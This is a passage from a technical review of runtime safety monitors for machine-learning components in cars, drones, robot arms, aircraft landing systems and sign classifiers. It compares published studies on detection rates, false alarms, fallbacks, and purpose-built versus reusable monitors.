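Popov and Strigini point out that an improvement is guaranteed to help only if it corrects some failures without introducing new ones. Strictly, the monitor must also still catch the remaining failures it caught before. If the sine program's output on some input changes from 1.3 to 0.4 and is still wrong, the checker no longer catches the failure. Retraining can change a network's output on any input, so it isn't guaranteed to help.

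*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, presented at the computer safety conference SAFECOMP in 2022) showed the effect in a driving simulator. The study tested a shortcut in which a developer measures the monitor's detection rate once, then estimates each new controller's accident rate by multiplying its rate of dangerous errors by the share the monitor misses. This would take much less testing than measuring every new version's accident rate directly, but it works only if the detection rate stays the same from one controller to the next.

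The researchers trained one neural network to do all of the driving and saved five versions during training, C1 to C5. The monitor, which contained no machine learning, used a laser scanner to track obstacles ahead and their relative speed, and braked when the car came too close. Each version attempted the same 2,400 trips, spread over four levels of traffic.

The researchers first ran every trip without the monitor. They then replayed it with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise an early false alarm might have slowed the car enough that it never met the hazard, and the monitor would have received credit for avoiding the crash by luck.

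The table compares C2 and C5, the two versions that crashed least often on their own. The share of crashes prevented is a slightly stricter measure than a detection rate, because the braking also has to succeed.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 and C5 | Share of crashes prevented, C2 and C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 and C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, 0.29 | 76%, 57% | 0.120, 0.125 |
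| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48, 0.32 | 73%, 54% | 0.130, 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69, 0.51 | 75%, 60% | 0.173, 0.204 |
| Twice the pedestrians and vehicles | 0.74, 0.55 | 74%, 60% | 0.192, 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, C5 on its own crashed 26 per cent less often than C2, but with the monitor it crashed 18 per cent more often. A developer who applied the monitor's results on C2 to C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels of traffic, but the average in the simulation was 0.174.

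The reversal is less certain in normal traffic, where the difference is small enough to come from rounding in the published figures. Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error, and all five versions come from one training run, so we can't tell from the experiment how often such reversals happen. With the monitor, C5 was also safer than C1, C3 and C4 at every level of traffic. Without it, the five versions crashed about once every one to three and a half kilometres, far more often than any car on sale. Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can occur, and that a safety argument therefore can't assume it won't.

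Their set-up also made the monitor look better than it might be in traffic, because the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one. On a real road, a car that brakes suddenly can be hit from behind. The monitor raised false alarms on between 0.4 and 1 per cent of frames. At ten frames a second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average, although several in a row may belong to the same event. Terrosi and colleagues add that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that are safe unless the monitor brakes partway through.

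### Measuring safety instead of detection

To compare monitors by their effect on the system, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three metrics. They start from two scores. The safety score S(x) adds up how safe the system is from the moment it receives a prediction for input x until the end of the trip. The mission score M(x) does the same for progress with the task. In the subscripts, f stands for the network alone, (f, m) for the network with its monitor, and Ω for an imaginary network that always gives the true answer. E averages over the inputs in the operational design domain, according to how often each occurs:

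safety gain = E[ S_(f, m)(x) − S_f(x) ]

residual hazard = E[ S_Ω(x) − S_(f, m)(x) ]

availability cost = E[ M_f(x) − M_(f, m)(x) ]

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the progress lost to the monitor's interventions. For a given network, safety gain and residual hazard add up to E[S_Ω(x) − S_f(x)], the total hazard from the network's errors. This total doesn't depend on the monitor, so more safety gain always means less residual hazard.

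This no longer holds when comparing different networks. If each accident in the invented two-version example counts as one point, the monitor's safety gain is 90 with version 1 and 8 with version 2, largely because version 2 leaves less hazard to remove. Residual hazard, the figure that matters to a passenger, is 10 with version 1 and 12 with version 2. A carmaker that advertised its monitor's safety gain would therefore have an incentive to fit the monitor to a bad network.

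If every error does the same harm, these metrics add nothing to the usual ones, because safety gain is then the detection rate multiplied by the network's error rate. But as Guerin and colleagues point out, reading a 30 speed limit as a 20 is less serious than reading a stop sign as a 30 speed limit.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pedestrian-detection network makes errors on 100 of 1,000 frames. It misses someone in the car's path in 20 of them, each counted as a harm of 1, and someone safely on the pavement in the other 80, each counted as 0. Two monitors each flag 50 of the errors and 45 of the 900 correct outputs, so each has a detection rate of 50 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

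| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged with a pedestrian in the path | 16 | 4 |
| Errors flagged with a pedestrian on the pavement | 34 | 46 |
| Safety gain | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Residual hazard | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Availability cost, at one point per alarm | 0.095 | 0.095 |

Monitor A removes four times as much hazard as monitor B at the same cost. Even with a higher detection rate than A, B could still be the worse choice if its extra detections were all on the pavement.

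In practice nobody can calculate the two scores exactly, so engineers estimate them from labelled data or simulation. Ferreira and colleagues recommend running the same scenarios with and without the monitor. They describe one team's test data, in which a monitoring system prevented every incident where a neural network would have steered an aircraft off the runway.

Guerin and colleagues had a less encouraging result with emergency braking. They simulated a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, and repeated the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor checked the contrast of each image and whether detected objects moved plausibly from frame to frame. It looked good when scored frame by frame, as the published figures correspond to a detection rate of about 76 per cent and a false alarm rate of about 9 per cent.

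The monitor prevented only half of the accidents, about four out of eight, and cut the time the car spent moving by 80 per cent. An alarm stopped the car for the rest of the 220-frame run, so one early false alarm could eliminate nearly the whole trip. A system that could drive on after a brief stop would have lost less driving time. The frame-by-frame rates were the same for either design, so they could not be used to predict this loss.

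False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In another test, a drone that had lost its position had to choose where to land in a city. A network marked candidate landing zones, and the monitor re-examined each one at higher resolution and rejected those that seemed to contain a road or a building. If it rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute where it was.

The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when judged on whether it rejected unsafe zones, but about a third when judged on where the drone ended up. Rejecting a good zone sometimes left the drone with a worse one or with only the parachute, and in those cases the monitor reduced safety.

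### Warnings that come too late

An alarm also has to come in time. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) studied alarm timing for a simulated robot arm trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. The arm picks up a box and carries it to a target. The researchers counted a drop as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table. Under familiar conditions, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 trials, with no dangerous drops. The researchers then changed the conditions in five ways and ran 100 trials of each.

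The researchers compared three OOD detectors. S-KNN measures how far the current state of the arm and box is from the nearest state in the training data. LSTM predicts the next several states and raises an alarm if the prediction is far off. PEDM predicts only the next state, but takes the arm's action into account. The researchers trained the detectors on 100 familiar trials and set each threshold so that 99 per cent of familiar time steps passed.

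The three were almost equal by the usual measure, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90 for telling changed conditions from familiar ones. To find out whether an alarm came early enough to prevent a dangerous drop, the researchers reran each trial that ended in one, freezing the arm at earlier and earlier moments until the drop no longer happened. They counted an alarm only if it came by that moment.

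| Change | Dangerous drops in 100 trials | Preventable by freezing the arm | S-KNN in time | LSTM in time | PEDM in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 10% | 13% | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 58% | 69% | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 92% | 67% | 75% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 18% | 32% | 29% |

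With the heavy box, the AUROCs were close (0.76, 0.77 and 0.78), but PEDM warned in time about four times as often as S-KNN. A heavy box looks normal until the arm tries to move it, so a detector has to pick up that the box isn't responding as expected. A box near the edge of the table is unusual from the start, and S-KNN's simple comparison did best in that case.

The low figures for the moving box have a different cause. The published rates match counts out of all 68 drops, including the 41 that freezing the arm could not have prevented. LSTM's 32 per cent therefore means that it prevented about 22 drops out of a possible 27. Even a perfect detector would have prevented only about five more, while a fallback better than freezing might have prevented some of the other 41.

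Averaged over the five changes, the detectors also raised alarms in between 81 and 85 per cent of the trials without a dangerous drop. With the sphere, every detector raised an alarm in at least 97 per cent of the 64 such trials. These alarms were correct as OOD detection, because the conditions had changed, but false as warnings of danger. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is overly sensitive and cannot distinguish dangerous unfamiliar situations from safe ones.

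The study did not measure whether unneeded stops did harm, so it shows where detection could have helped but not where it would have made the arm less safe. A frozen arm fails to do its work but is probably harmless in most cases. A car that stops on a motorway can be dangerous.

### A condition for a safer system

A rough formula shows how detection, timing, the fallback and false alarms combine. Let p be the probability of a dangerous error in a given frame, d the share of those errors that the monitor flags in time, and s the share of those that the fallback then prevents. Let H be the average harm of such an error, a the share of other frames with an alarm, and G the average harm of an unneeded intervention. Then

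safety gain ≈ p × d × s × H − (1 − p) × a × G

A higher d helps only in proportion to s, and only if a doesn't rise too much with it. The rarer dangerous errors are, the less a can rise before it cancels the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one frame in 100,000 contains a dangerous error and the monitor raises a false alarm on one frame in 1,000. False alarms are then about a hundred times as common as dangerous errors. Even if the monitor and its fallback prevent every accident, they make the car less safe when the average unneeded intervention does more than a hundredth of the harm of an accident.

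This is another reason an unchanged monitor becomes harder to justify as the controller improves. As p falls, there is less harm to prevent, while the harm from false alarms stays about the same. At some point the carmaker has to reduce the false alarm rate or choose a gentler fallback, even if the monitor still catches the same share of errors.

### From testing each system to building for each system

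The results show that engineers have to evaluate a monitor together with its component, its fallback and its surroundings. Guerin and colleagues say this of their metrics, which hold only for one network in one operational design domain, and they do not think an evaluation procedure that ignores the application or the model is realistic for safety-critical systems. The conclusion of the no-free-lunch argument, that engineers must build a monitor for each system, is a stronger claim. A tyre maker, for example, may have to test a tyre on every model of car without having to design a new tyre for each.

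The simulator experiment fits awkwardly with the stronger claim. Its monitor checked for one hazard, a collision with something ahead, and responded with a fallback suited to that hazard. It was therefore close to a safety cage in the argument's sense, not a general-purpose anomaly detector, yet it still lost much of its effectiveness when the controller changed.

In the same experiment, Terrosi and colleagues used a monitor based partly on an open-source obstacle detector and left it unchanged for all five controllers. It prevented more than half of the crashes with every controller and at every level of traffic. This result supports the case for reusable monitors, although the percentage may differ for another controller.

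The robot-arm study comes closer to supporting purpose-built monitors, because the best detector depended on the change. An engineer has reason to choose PEDM when expecting heavy boxes and S-KNN when expecting badly placed ones. But both are general methods that the researchers fitted to the arm's data. Choosing between them, or running both, requires knowing the arm's likely problems but not building a new monitor. In the benchmark rankings, too, the best detector varied with the setting.

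To support the stronger claim, someone would have to fit several systems first with a purpose-built monitor and then with a reused one, and compare the residual hazard when both monitors reduce availability equally. None of these studies did that. Popov and Strigini's equations don't settle the question either, because they apply to any monitor, regardless of its designer or purpose.

To calculate residual hazard, engineers must list what can go wrong, judge how bad each outcome is, and work out how much warning the fallback needs. That is most of the knowledge they would need to design a monitor for the system, so a purpose-built monitor takes less extra effort than it first seems. Whether that effort is worth it depends on how far the reused monitor falls short in the test.

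## How is a domain-specific safety cage built?

Engineers build a safety cage by identifying the hazards that could lead to accidents, turning each one into a property that a monitor can test at run time, choosing what the monitor observes, setting its thresholds and choosing a fallback. Ferreira and colleagues organise their survey around nearly the same steps, with evaluation as the last.

### From a hazard to a rule

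Engineers can identify hazards with methods that are older than machine learning. Machin and co-workers, whose procedure the survey describes, used a form of HAZOP, in which analysts go through the system's intended behaviour and ask what would happen if each step came late, too strongly or not at all. This produces a list of objectives in ordinary language, such as "the car must not hit a pedestrian".

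A computer cannot check that sentence, so the engineers have to restate it as a condition on quantities the system can measure, as in the factory robot's braking-distance rule. The emergency brake needs its camera, and the raw pixel values have to be interpreted before they are useful. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the engineers have to monitor the network that finds the pedestrians, so the condition must refer to that network's input, internal activity or output.

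Most monitors for neural networks check whether the output is correct. A hazard analysis can narrow this condition to the errors that are dangerous. Suppose a car at 50 km/h needs about 15 metres to stop. If the network misses a pedestrian 60 metres away in one frame, it has many more frames to detect her, but at 16 metres it has almost none. The survey cites Dreossi and co-workers, who found that an obstacle detector's errors endangered a car only at certain speeds and distances, and Salay and co-workers, who worked out how severe each kind of misclassification would be. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using such results to focus a monitor on the dangerous cases, which they say nobody had yet tried for machine learning. A general-purpose monitor could not do this because it has no information about speeds, distances or consequences.

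The monitor can observe the network's input, its internal activity, its output or a separate sensor. A check on the input can run before the network does, but it cannot predict errors on ordinary-looking images. Internal activity contains more information about how the network has processed the image, but researchers have not agreed on which layer to use. Checks on the output can rely on common-sense knowledge of the task. For example, Kang and co-workers flagged objects that kept appearing and disappearing from one video frame to the next.

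A separate sensor gives the most independent check, but mainly for tasks that involve geometry. Zhou and co-workers compared a network's map of a street scene with laser measurements, which can show a solid object where the network reports open road. A laser cannot read a speed sign, however, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that simple sensors cannot adequately monitor purely semantic tasks such as classification. A digital map could supply the expected speed limit, but it would be wrong at roadworks, where misreading a sign may matter most.

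The threshold determines how much evidence the monitor needs before it raises an alarm. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that one wrong output rarely causes an accident in well-designed industrial systems, because the designers have removed all single points of failure. A network that stays wrong is more dangerous, since something else may fail in the meantime. They propose checking the current output, its recent history and its trend. For a camera that takes thirty frames a second, waiting for three suspicious frames in a row delays the alarm by less than a tenth of a second. If false alarms occurred independently on one frame in a hundred, three in a row would start at only about one frame in a million. In practice, false alarms come in runs, because whatever confuses the monitor is usually still there in the next frame, so the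 benefit would be smaller.

Finally, the engineers need a fallback that is safe without the suspect output. The survey describes a design by Phan and co-workers that switches from a learned controller to a simpler one. This is harder when the network supplies perception, because the simpler controller also needs the locations of pedestrians. Handing control to the driver can be dangerous if there are only seconds to react, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway. Milder responses are sometimes possible. A system that cannot distinguish a car from a truck could treat the object as a vehicle, and a drone could take another image with a higher-resolution camera.

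All of this takes expert effort, and Ferreira and colleagues note that checks based on knowledge of one application need a new design for the next. They add that such checks seem to raise more false alarms and may be impossible to design for some tasks.

### Limits on braking

The cages that Kuutti and colleagues designed for motorway driving limit what a neural network can do with the brakes. The hazard is a collision with the vehicle ahead. Two quantities measure the risk. Let x be the distance to that vehicle, v the car's own speed and v_rel the speed at which the gap is closing. Then

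time headway h = x / v

time to collision c = x / v_rel

The cages need both c and headway. Two cars driving close together at the same speed will never collide if nothing changes, so c gives no warning, but the car behind has little time to react if the other brakes. The short headway reveals this risk. A car approaching much slower traffic may still have a long headway, and then c gives the earlier warning.

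Each quantity sets a minimum braking level between 0 and 1, where 1 is full braking. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, give the exact rules:

| Time headway h | Minimum braking | Time to collision c | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.6 s | 0 | Above 2.5 s | 0 |
| 1.0 to 1.6 s | 1 − 0.5h | 1.5 to 2.5 s | 1.25 − 0.5c |
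| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 1.5 − h | 1.0 to 1.5 s | 2 − c |
| Up to 0.5 s | 1 | Up to 1.0 s | 1 |

The car applies the network's own braking unless the minimum from h or c is higher, in which case it applies the larger of the two minimums.

Because h depends on speed, the headway limit of 1.6 seconds corresponds to 48 metres at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and 24 metres at half that speed. If the car is doing 30 metres per second and follows another at the same speed 36 metres ahead, h is 1.2 seconds and the minimum braking is 0.4. If it is instead 50 metres behind a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second, h is just above the limit, but c is 2 seconds, so the minimum braking is 0.25.

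Kuutti and colleagues tested the cages in a driving simulator with two networks trained to imitate the simulator's built-in driver. The training data covered two hours of driving on dry roads with no emergency braking. One network had three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The other had a single hidden layer of 10 neurons, and the researchers deliberately made it perform poorly so that the cages would have errors to correct. The tests included slippery roads, and the vehicle ahead braked hard about once an hour.

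| Controller, 10 hours of driving each | Collisions | Interventions by the cages | Shortest headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network with cages | 0 | 0 | 1.74 s |
| Small network without cages | 6 | – | 0 s |
| Small network with cages | 0 | 360 | 0.78 s |
| Small network with cages, retrained | 0 | 198 | 1.15 s |

When the vehicle ahead braked hard, the small network first slowed down and then accelerated into it. The cages prevented this by intervening for a total of 14.4 seconds, or 0.04 per cent of the driving time. The researchers then added the interventions to the training data as examples of correct braking, and the retrained network needed fewer of them. In the 2021 paper they also used the cages during reinforcement learning, and they report that a small network could then learn to drive safely, which it could not do with reinforcement learning alone.

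The large network never triggered the cages, so the experiment shows that they did not disturb a good controller, but not that they made it safer. The experiment's ten hours also included only about ten emergency stops. When Terrosi and colleagues simulated city traffic with pedestrians and crossing vehicles, many crashes occurred despite a similar braking monitor.

Engineers can read the rules of these cages and test them by conventional methods. Reading the rules also shows what they leave out. They set a minimum for braking but no maximum, so they don't prevent a network from braking hard on an empty motorway. They also don't limit steering or account for how slippery the road is. At 30 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the lowest in the tests, a car needs about 115 metres to stop, but the cages don't require braking for a stationary vehicle until it is 75 metres away.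 The tests could not reveal this, because the vehicle ahead normally drove at 17 metres per second or more.

In the simulator, the cages and the network also used the same measurements of speed and distance. If a faulty sensor showed an empty road, the error would affect both. One design principle that Kaakai and Raffi report from a French industrial research programme is that a monitor must not share a dangerous failure mode with the component it monitors. A real car could follow this principle by giving the cages data from a radar that the network does not use.

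### Checks on conditions and plausibility

Engineers who cannot check a network's answer directly can still check whether the conditions suit the network, and whether the answer is physically possible.

Kaakai and Raffi built a monitor for a network that inspects photographs of rear-axle welds in a Renault factory. Together with Renault's staff, they identified brightness and blur as the conditions that most affected the network. They then altered test images step by step to find where the network's performance fell sharply, and set the monitor's limits there. The limits are therefore specific to this network, although brightness and blur matter to almost any camera system.

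LNE, a French testing and certification body, evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images with added darkness, brightness or motion blur. The monitor flagged 90 to 100 per cent of the images with medium or strong disturbance, depending on the type of disturbance. But 21 to 32 per cent of its alarms were for images with little or no disturbance, which Kaakai and Raffi consider too many. The test did not measure how many of the network's errors the monitor caught. The monitor would not flag a sharp, well-lit photograph of a cracked weld, even if the network classified the weld as sound.

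A plausibility check can catch some errors in good conditions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes one for an aircraft that works out its position from a camera image of the runway. A network marks known points, such as the runway's corners, and gives a standard deviation σ for each coordinate as a measure of its uncertainty. Because a network can be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images, the researchers added a check based on the runway's known shape.

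The check first finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the marked corners. It then calculates where the real corners would appear in an image taken from there, and compares these points with the network's. If Δ is the difference in one coordinate, the total mismatch is

S = sum of (Δ / σ)² over all coordinates

If S is large, no aircraft position could produce the corners the network marked, so the system rejects them. Satellite-navigation receivers use the same idea, known as receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, to find a faulty signal among several that should agree.

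The threshold comes from the expected distribution of S. Four corners have eight coordinates, and fitting the aircraft's position and orientation uses up six of them. If the network's errors follow the normal distributions it predicts, S approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, and exceeds 9.2 about 1% of the time. A threshold of 9.2 therefore gives a false alarm rate of about 1%, and calculating this rate requires no examples of failure. As with SINTEF's first detector, the rate is correct only if the assumed distribution is correct. Valentin and colleagues found that the predicted uncertainties matched the actual errors well on their runway images, and report that the check could detect and reject faulty outputs.

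The check cannot detect some errors. Four corners can be wrong in eight independent ways, and to a first approximation six of these look like a change in the aircraft's position or orientation. If the network marks a parallel runway of the same size, the corners fit together perfectly and S is small, but the calculated position is wrong. Marking more points would make the check stricter about shape but would not catch this error. Comparing the calculated position with one from satellite navigation could catch it, if the satellite position were accurate enough to tell the two runways apart.

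Overconfidence on unfamiliar images makes the check more sensitive because a small σ enlarges S. An overly large σ shrinks S and can hide a real mismatch, so the system should also reject predictions that are too uncertain to be useful.

### A monitor trained on degraded images

A plausibility check is of little use for speed signs, since 50 and 80 are both possible limits. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) instead trained a second network to judge when a sign classifier is likely to be unreliable. The classifier they chose was right on 98 per cent of its 4,110 test images, which were small pictures of German signs for seven speed limits.

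They began by asking what could go wrong on the road. Fog and spray add haze, and rain or grease on the lens blurs the picture. Haze of strength ε mixes each pixel x with a uniform haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

For blur, they replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. They used five strengths of each effect, including none, and lowered the highest strengths after looking at the results, to keep the pictures realistic. Applying all 25 combinations to each of the 4,110 images gave 102,750 images.

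They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each combination and matched it to a response by the car:

| Classifier's accuracy | Response | Combinations of haze and blur |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit the top speed, to allow more time to read each sign | 7 |
| Below 40% | Hand over to a person or stop | 3 |

The second network learned to sort pictures into these three groups, and did so correctly for 92 per cent of test images. This is a safety cage because it connects accuracy to response. A different car, or one that could check signs against a map, might need different thresholds and therefore different labels, even with the same classifier. Vardal and colleagues warn that poorly chosen labels lead to missed dangers or to so many warnings that people switch the monitor off.

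The monitor was right 92 per cent of the time, but one that always answered "drive normally" would be right 60 per cent of the time, because 15 of the 25 combinations belong to the first group. The researchers also shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so nearly every test image shows a sign that was also in the training set with other amounts of haze or blur. They did not test the monitor on new signs, real fog, or amounts of haze or blur between the five chosen levels.

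The monitor learns about conditions, not individual errors. All images with the same haze and blur have the same label, whether or not the classifier read them correctly. If the classifier is right on 75 per cent of them, they are all labelled "drive normally", including the quarter it misread. Likewise, the monitor is not trained to flag the 2 per cent of clear images that the classifier gets wrong. Vardal and colleagues intend it to estimate the current level of risk, and it can be useful for that even if it never identifies a wrong answer. But the car needs some other protection against isolated errors, such as reading the same sign several times.

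The method also depends on which effects are listed. A sticker that turns a 3 into an 8 is neither haze nor blur, so a monitor trained only on those two effects has not learned to detect it. Each new effect with five strengths multiplies the number of combinations by five, so four effects would need 625 combinations and over 2.5 million images. Vardal and colleagues reduce the number of effects by modelling how the image changes rather than what caused the change, since fog and spray can both appear as haze.

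### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three types of monitor together on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They adapted YOLOv5-n, a small and fast object detector, using only training images inside the operational design domain (ODD). After they set some aside for validation, 6,410 images of 22 runways remained for training. The first test used 2,212 synthetic images, some of them outside the ODD. Each showed one of 79 other runways.

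The ODD monitor applied a written rule to the aircraft's position and attitude. Satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply both in flight. The aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Roll, pitch and yaw had limits too. The ODD also required clear daylight, but the monitor could not check this because the images came with no weather data.

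The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor used brightness, saturation, entropy and quantity of edges. The third monitor checked for out-of-model-scope inputs. It recorded the values in the network's last layer before the output for correct detections in training, grouped them, and drew a box around each group's range of values. In use, it raised an alarm when a detection's values fell outside every box. The ODD and OOD monitors ran before the network, and the scope monitor ran after it.

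An output counted as correct only if the network found the runway, reported no others and drew a rectangle whose overlap with the true one was at least 70 per cent of the area the two covered together. By this standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

Dario and colleagues count every error as equally harmful, so their three measures are shares of all the images. Safety gain is the share with errors caught, residual hazard is the share with errors missed, and availability cost is the share with correct outputs rejected. The last two columns of the table convert these shares into a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

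| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| ODD and scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
| OOD and scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
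| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Each monitor alone caught about a fifth of the errors, and all three together caught nearly half. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate ones.

The false alarm rates make this result less impressive. The ODD and OOD monitors flagged correct outputs almost as often as they flagged errors, and with about 450 errors in the test, differences this small could be due to chance. Only the scope monitor clearly separated errors from correct outputs. Together the three monitors rejected 41 per cent of the images and caught errors on 9.7 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on about 8.2 per cent. Monitors that raised alarms independently of one another would also have caught about half of the errors, so the combined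 result doesn't show that each type covers failures that the others systematically miss.

This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor. An aircraft outside the landing cone should not be using the system, so rejecting its images is right even when the network finds the runway. The loss of availability also depends on how many such images the test contains, and a normal approach would contain fewer. But by the same reasoning, the monitor's safety gain comes partly from testing the network in conditions it was not meant for.

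In the second test, Dario and colleagues altered the same images with five kinds of disturbance at three strengths each. They left out the ODD monitor because the aircraft's recorded position was unchanged. The ODD as written lists fog as a hazard by excluding it, but the rule could not detect fog from the available data. The table shows some of their results, converted into detection and false alarm rates.

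| Disturbance | Images the network got wrong | OOD monitor: detection rate, false alarm rate | Scope monitor: detection rate, false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28% | 85%, 80% | 23%, 12% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76%, 79% | 22%, 12% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16%, 22% | 16%, 18% |
| Defocus blur, large | 62% | 100%, 100% | 21%, 40% |
| Gaussian noise, large | 82% | 100%, 100% | 6%, 46% |

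The OOD monitor left no residual hazard under heavy noise because it rejected every image. It rejected every image in five of the fifteen conditions. Dario and colleagues defend this as a precaution, which is reasonable when the network is wrong four times in five. In medium fog, however, the network was right on about three quarters of the images, and the monitor rejected most of those too. With medium frosted blur, the monitor missed five errors in six, presumably because the blur left the four image properties within their usual ranges.

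The scope monitor did worst where the network was least reliable. Under heavy noise it caught 6 per cent of the errors but flagged 46 per cent of the correct outputs. This is probably because it examines the network's detections, and the network may report none if noise hides the runway completely. Dario and colleagues explain more generally that the monitor depends on the network's internal processing, so whatever disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor. They recommend filtering out abnormal images first and using the scope monitor on the rest.

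For a landing system, the engineers could cover the likely gap by treating the absence of any detection as an alarm, since an aircraft inside the landing cone should have a runway in view. They could also add the geometric check by Valentin and colleagues to reject impossible runway shapes. Dario and colleagues did not test either addition, and they consider the availability of their monitored system too low for safety-critical use.

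Their experiment also leaves out most of the hazard analysis that is supposed to be the first step in building a safety cage. It counts a rectangle that overlaps the true runway by 69 per cent as the same failure as a missed runway. It also counts an error three miles out the same as one just before touchdown, although a pilot has time to correct the first but perhaps not the second. To set thresholds that reflect these differences, the engineers would need to know how large a position error the aircraft can tolerate at each distance and how long it needs to break off the landing.

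## How much of a monitor can be reused across systems?

To monitor one runway detector, Dario and colleagues defined an operational design domain, measured thousands of training images and recorded values from inside the network. A team with a different detector would have to do most of this again. Supporters of general-purpose monitors want to avoid this repetition and now have working software and some proofs.

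### The case for a shared monitor

Building a monitor for one system takes the time of people who understand both that system's hazards and machine learning, and such people are scarce. Even practitioners who knew their products told interviewers in 2023 that they found monitors hard to specify. Such a monitor is also new software that hardly anyone has tested. Even the simple rules of Kuutti's braking cages had a gap that the simulator tests could not reveal.

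Software shared across systems gets more use, so its faults are more likely to be found. Suppose a programming fault in a monitor causes a failure once in 10,000 hours on average. A team that tests its own monitor for 1,000 hours has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure. If a hundred teams each run the same monitor for 1,000 hours, at least one of them will almost certainly see it. This applies only to faults in the shared software, and a monitor without bugs can still suit one component better than another, as Popov and Strigini's sine checker did. Sharing also means that a fault missed by all hundred teams is present in all hundred systems.

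Khokhar and colleagues, arguing from the developer's side, object that earlier monitors need access to the inside of a classifier, take many complicated steps to set up, or work on only one kind of data. Their own monitor, SPROUT, treats the classifier as a black box and needs only its probability for each class, which common machine-learning libraries already provide.

A year earlier, the same group argued more broadly in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) that engineers should stop pursuing a classifier that never errs and instead design classifiers to give no answer rather than a wrong one. The rest of the system can't tell a wrong answer from a right one and acts on it, but a missing answer is easy to detect, and engineers have long designed systems to cope with one. In railway control, for example, components exchange signals in regular cycles, and the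 system treats a component that stays silent for many cycles as faulty. A classifier that withholds doubtful answers fits this design well.

The 2025 paper describes nine arrangements that make a classifier withhold answers. Four of them check its input, its output, its running time or its own confidence, and a fifth, a wrapper such as SPROUT, combines several kinds of check. The other four use more than one classifier, and either try a backup when the first gives no answer or combine several answers. All nine are general, but the choice among them depends on the system. In experiments on tables and images, Khokhar and colleagues found that input checks were a good choice for systems that can tolerate many missing answers, and that backups were better when accuracy has priority.

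### How SPROUT works

SPROUT passes its measures of uncertainty to a second trained classifier, called the adjudicator, which accepts or rejects each prediction.

There are nine kinds of measure. Two use only the class probabilities. One measures how far the highest probability falls short of 1, and the other measures their entropy, which is greatest when all classes are equally likely. Two more use the input. One counts how many of its values lie outside their usual range, and the other measures how badly an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its inputs, reproduces it. A fifth finds the most similar training examples and counts how many of them the classifier puts in the same class. The remaining four use other classifiers trained on the same task, mostly to check whether they agree with the prediction.

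For a single checking classifier, the agreement measure is the entropy of the checker's probabilities, made positive if the two classifiers agree and negative if they don't. Khokhar and colleagues interpret a value of +1 as strong evidence that the prediction is right. The printed formula doesn't fit this interpretation, because entropy is 1 when the checker is completely unsure and 0 when it is certain. They presumably meant 1 minus the entropy.

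SPROUT is unusually reusable because its adjudicator receives the uncertainty measures but not the original data. The same adjudicator can in principle judge predictions about network traffic and about hard disks. To train one for tabular data, Khokhar and colleagues trained nine classifiers on each of 26 datasets and recorded the measures for every prediction, along with whether it was wrong, which gave them over 13 million examples. They then tested the adjudicator on five datasets they had left out, and repeated the process with five different divisions of the data.

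The 31 tables cover network attacks, attempts to fool biometric sensors, hardware failures and connected devices. The researchers trained an adjudicator on three of the four image collections and tested it on the fourth. They built a separate version for classifiers that learn without labels.

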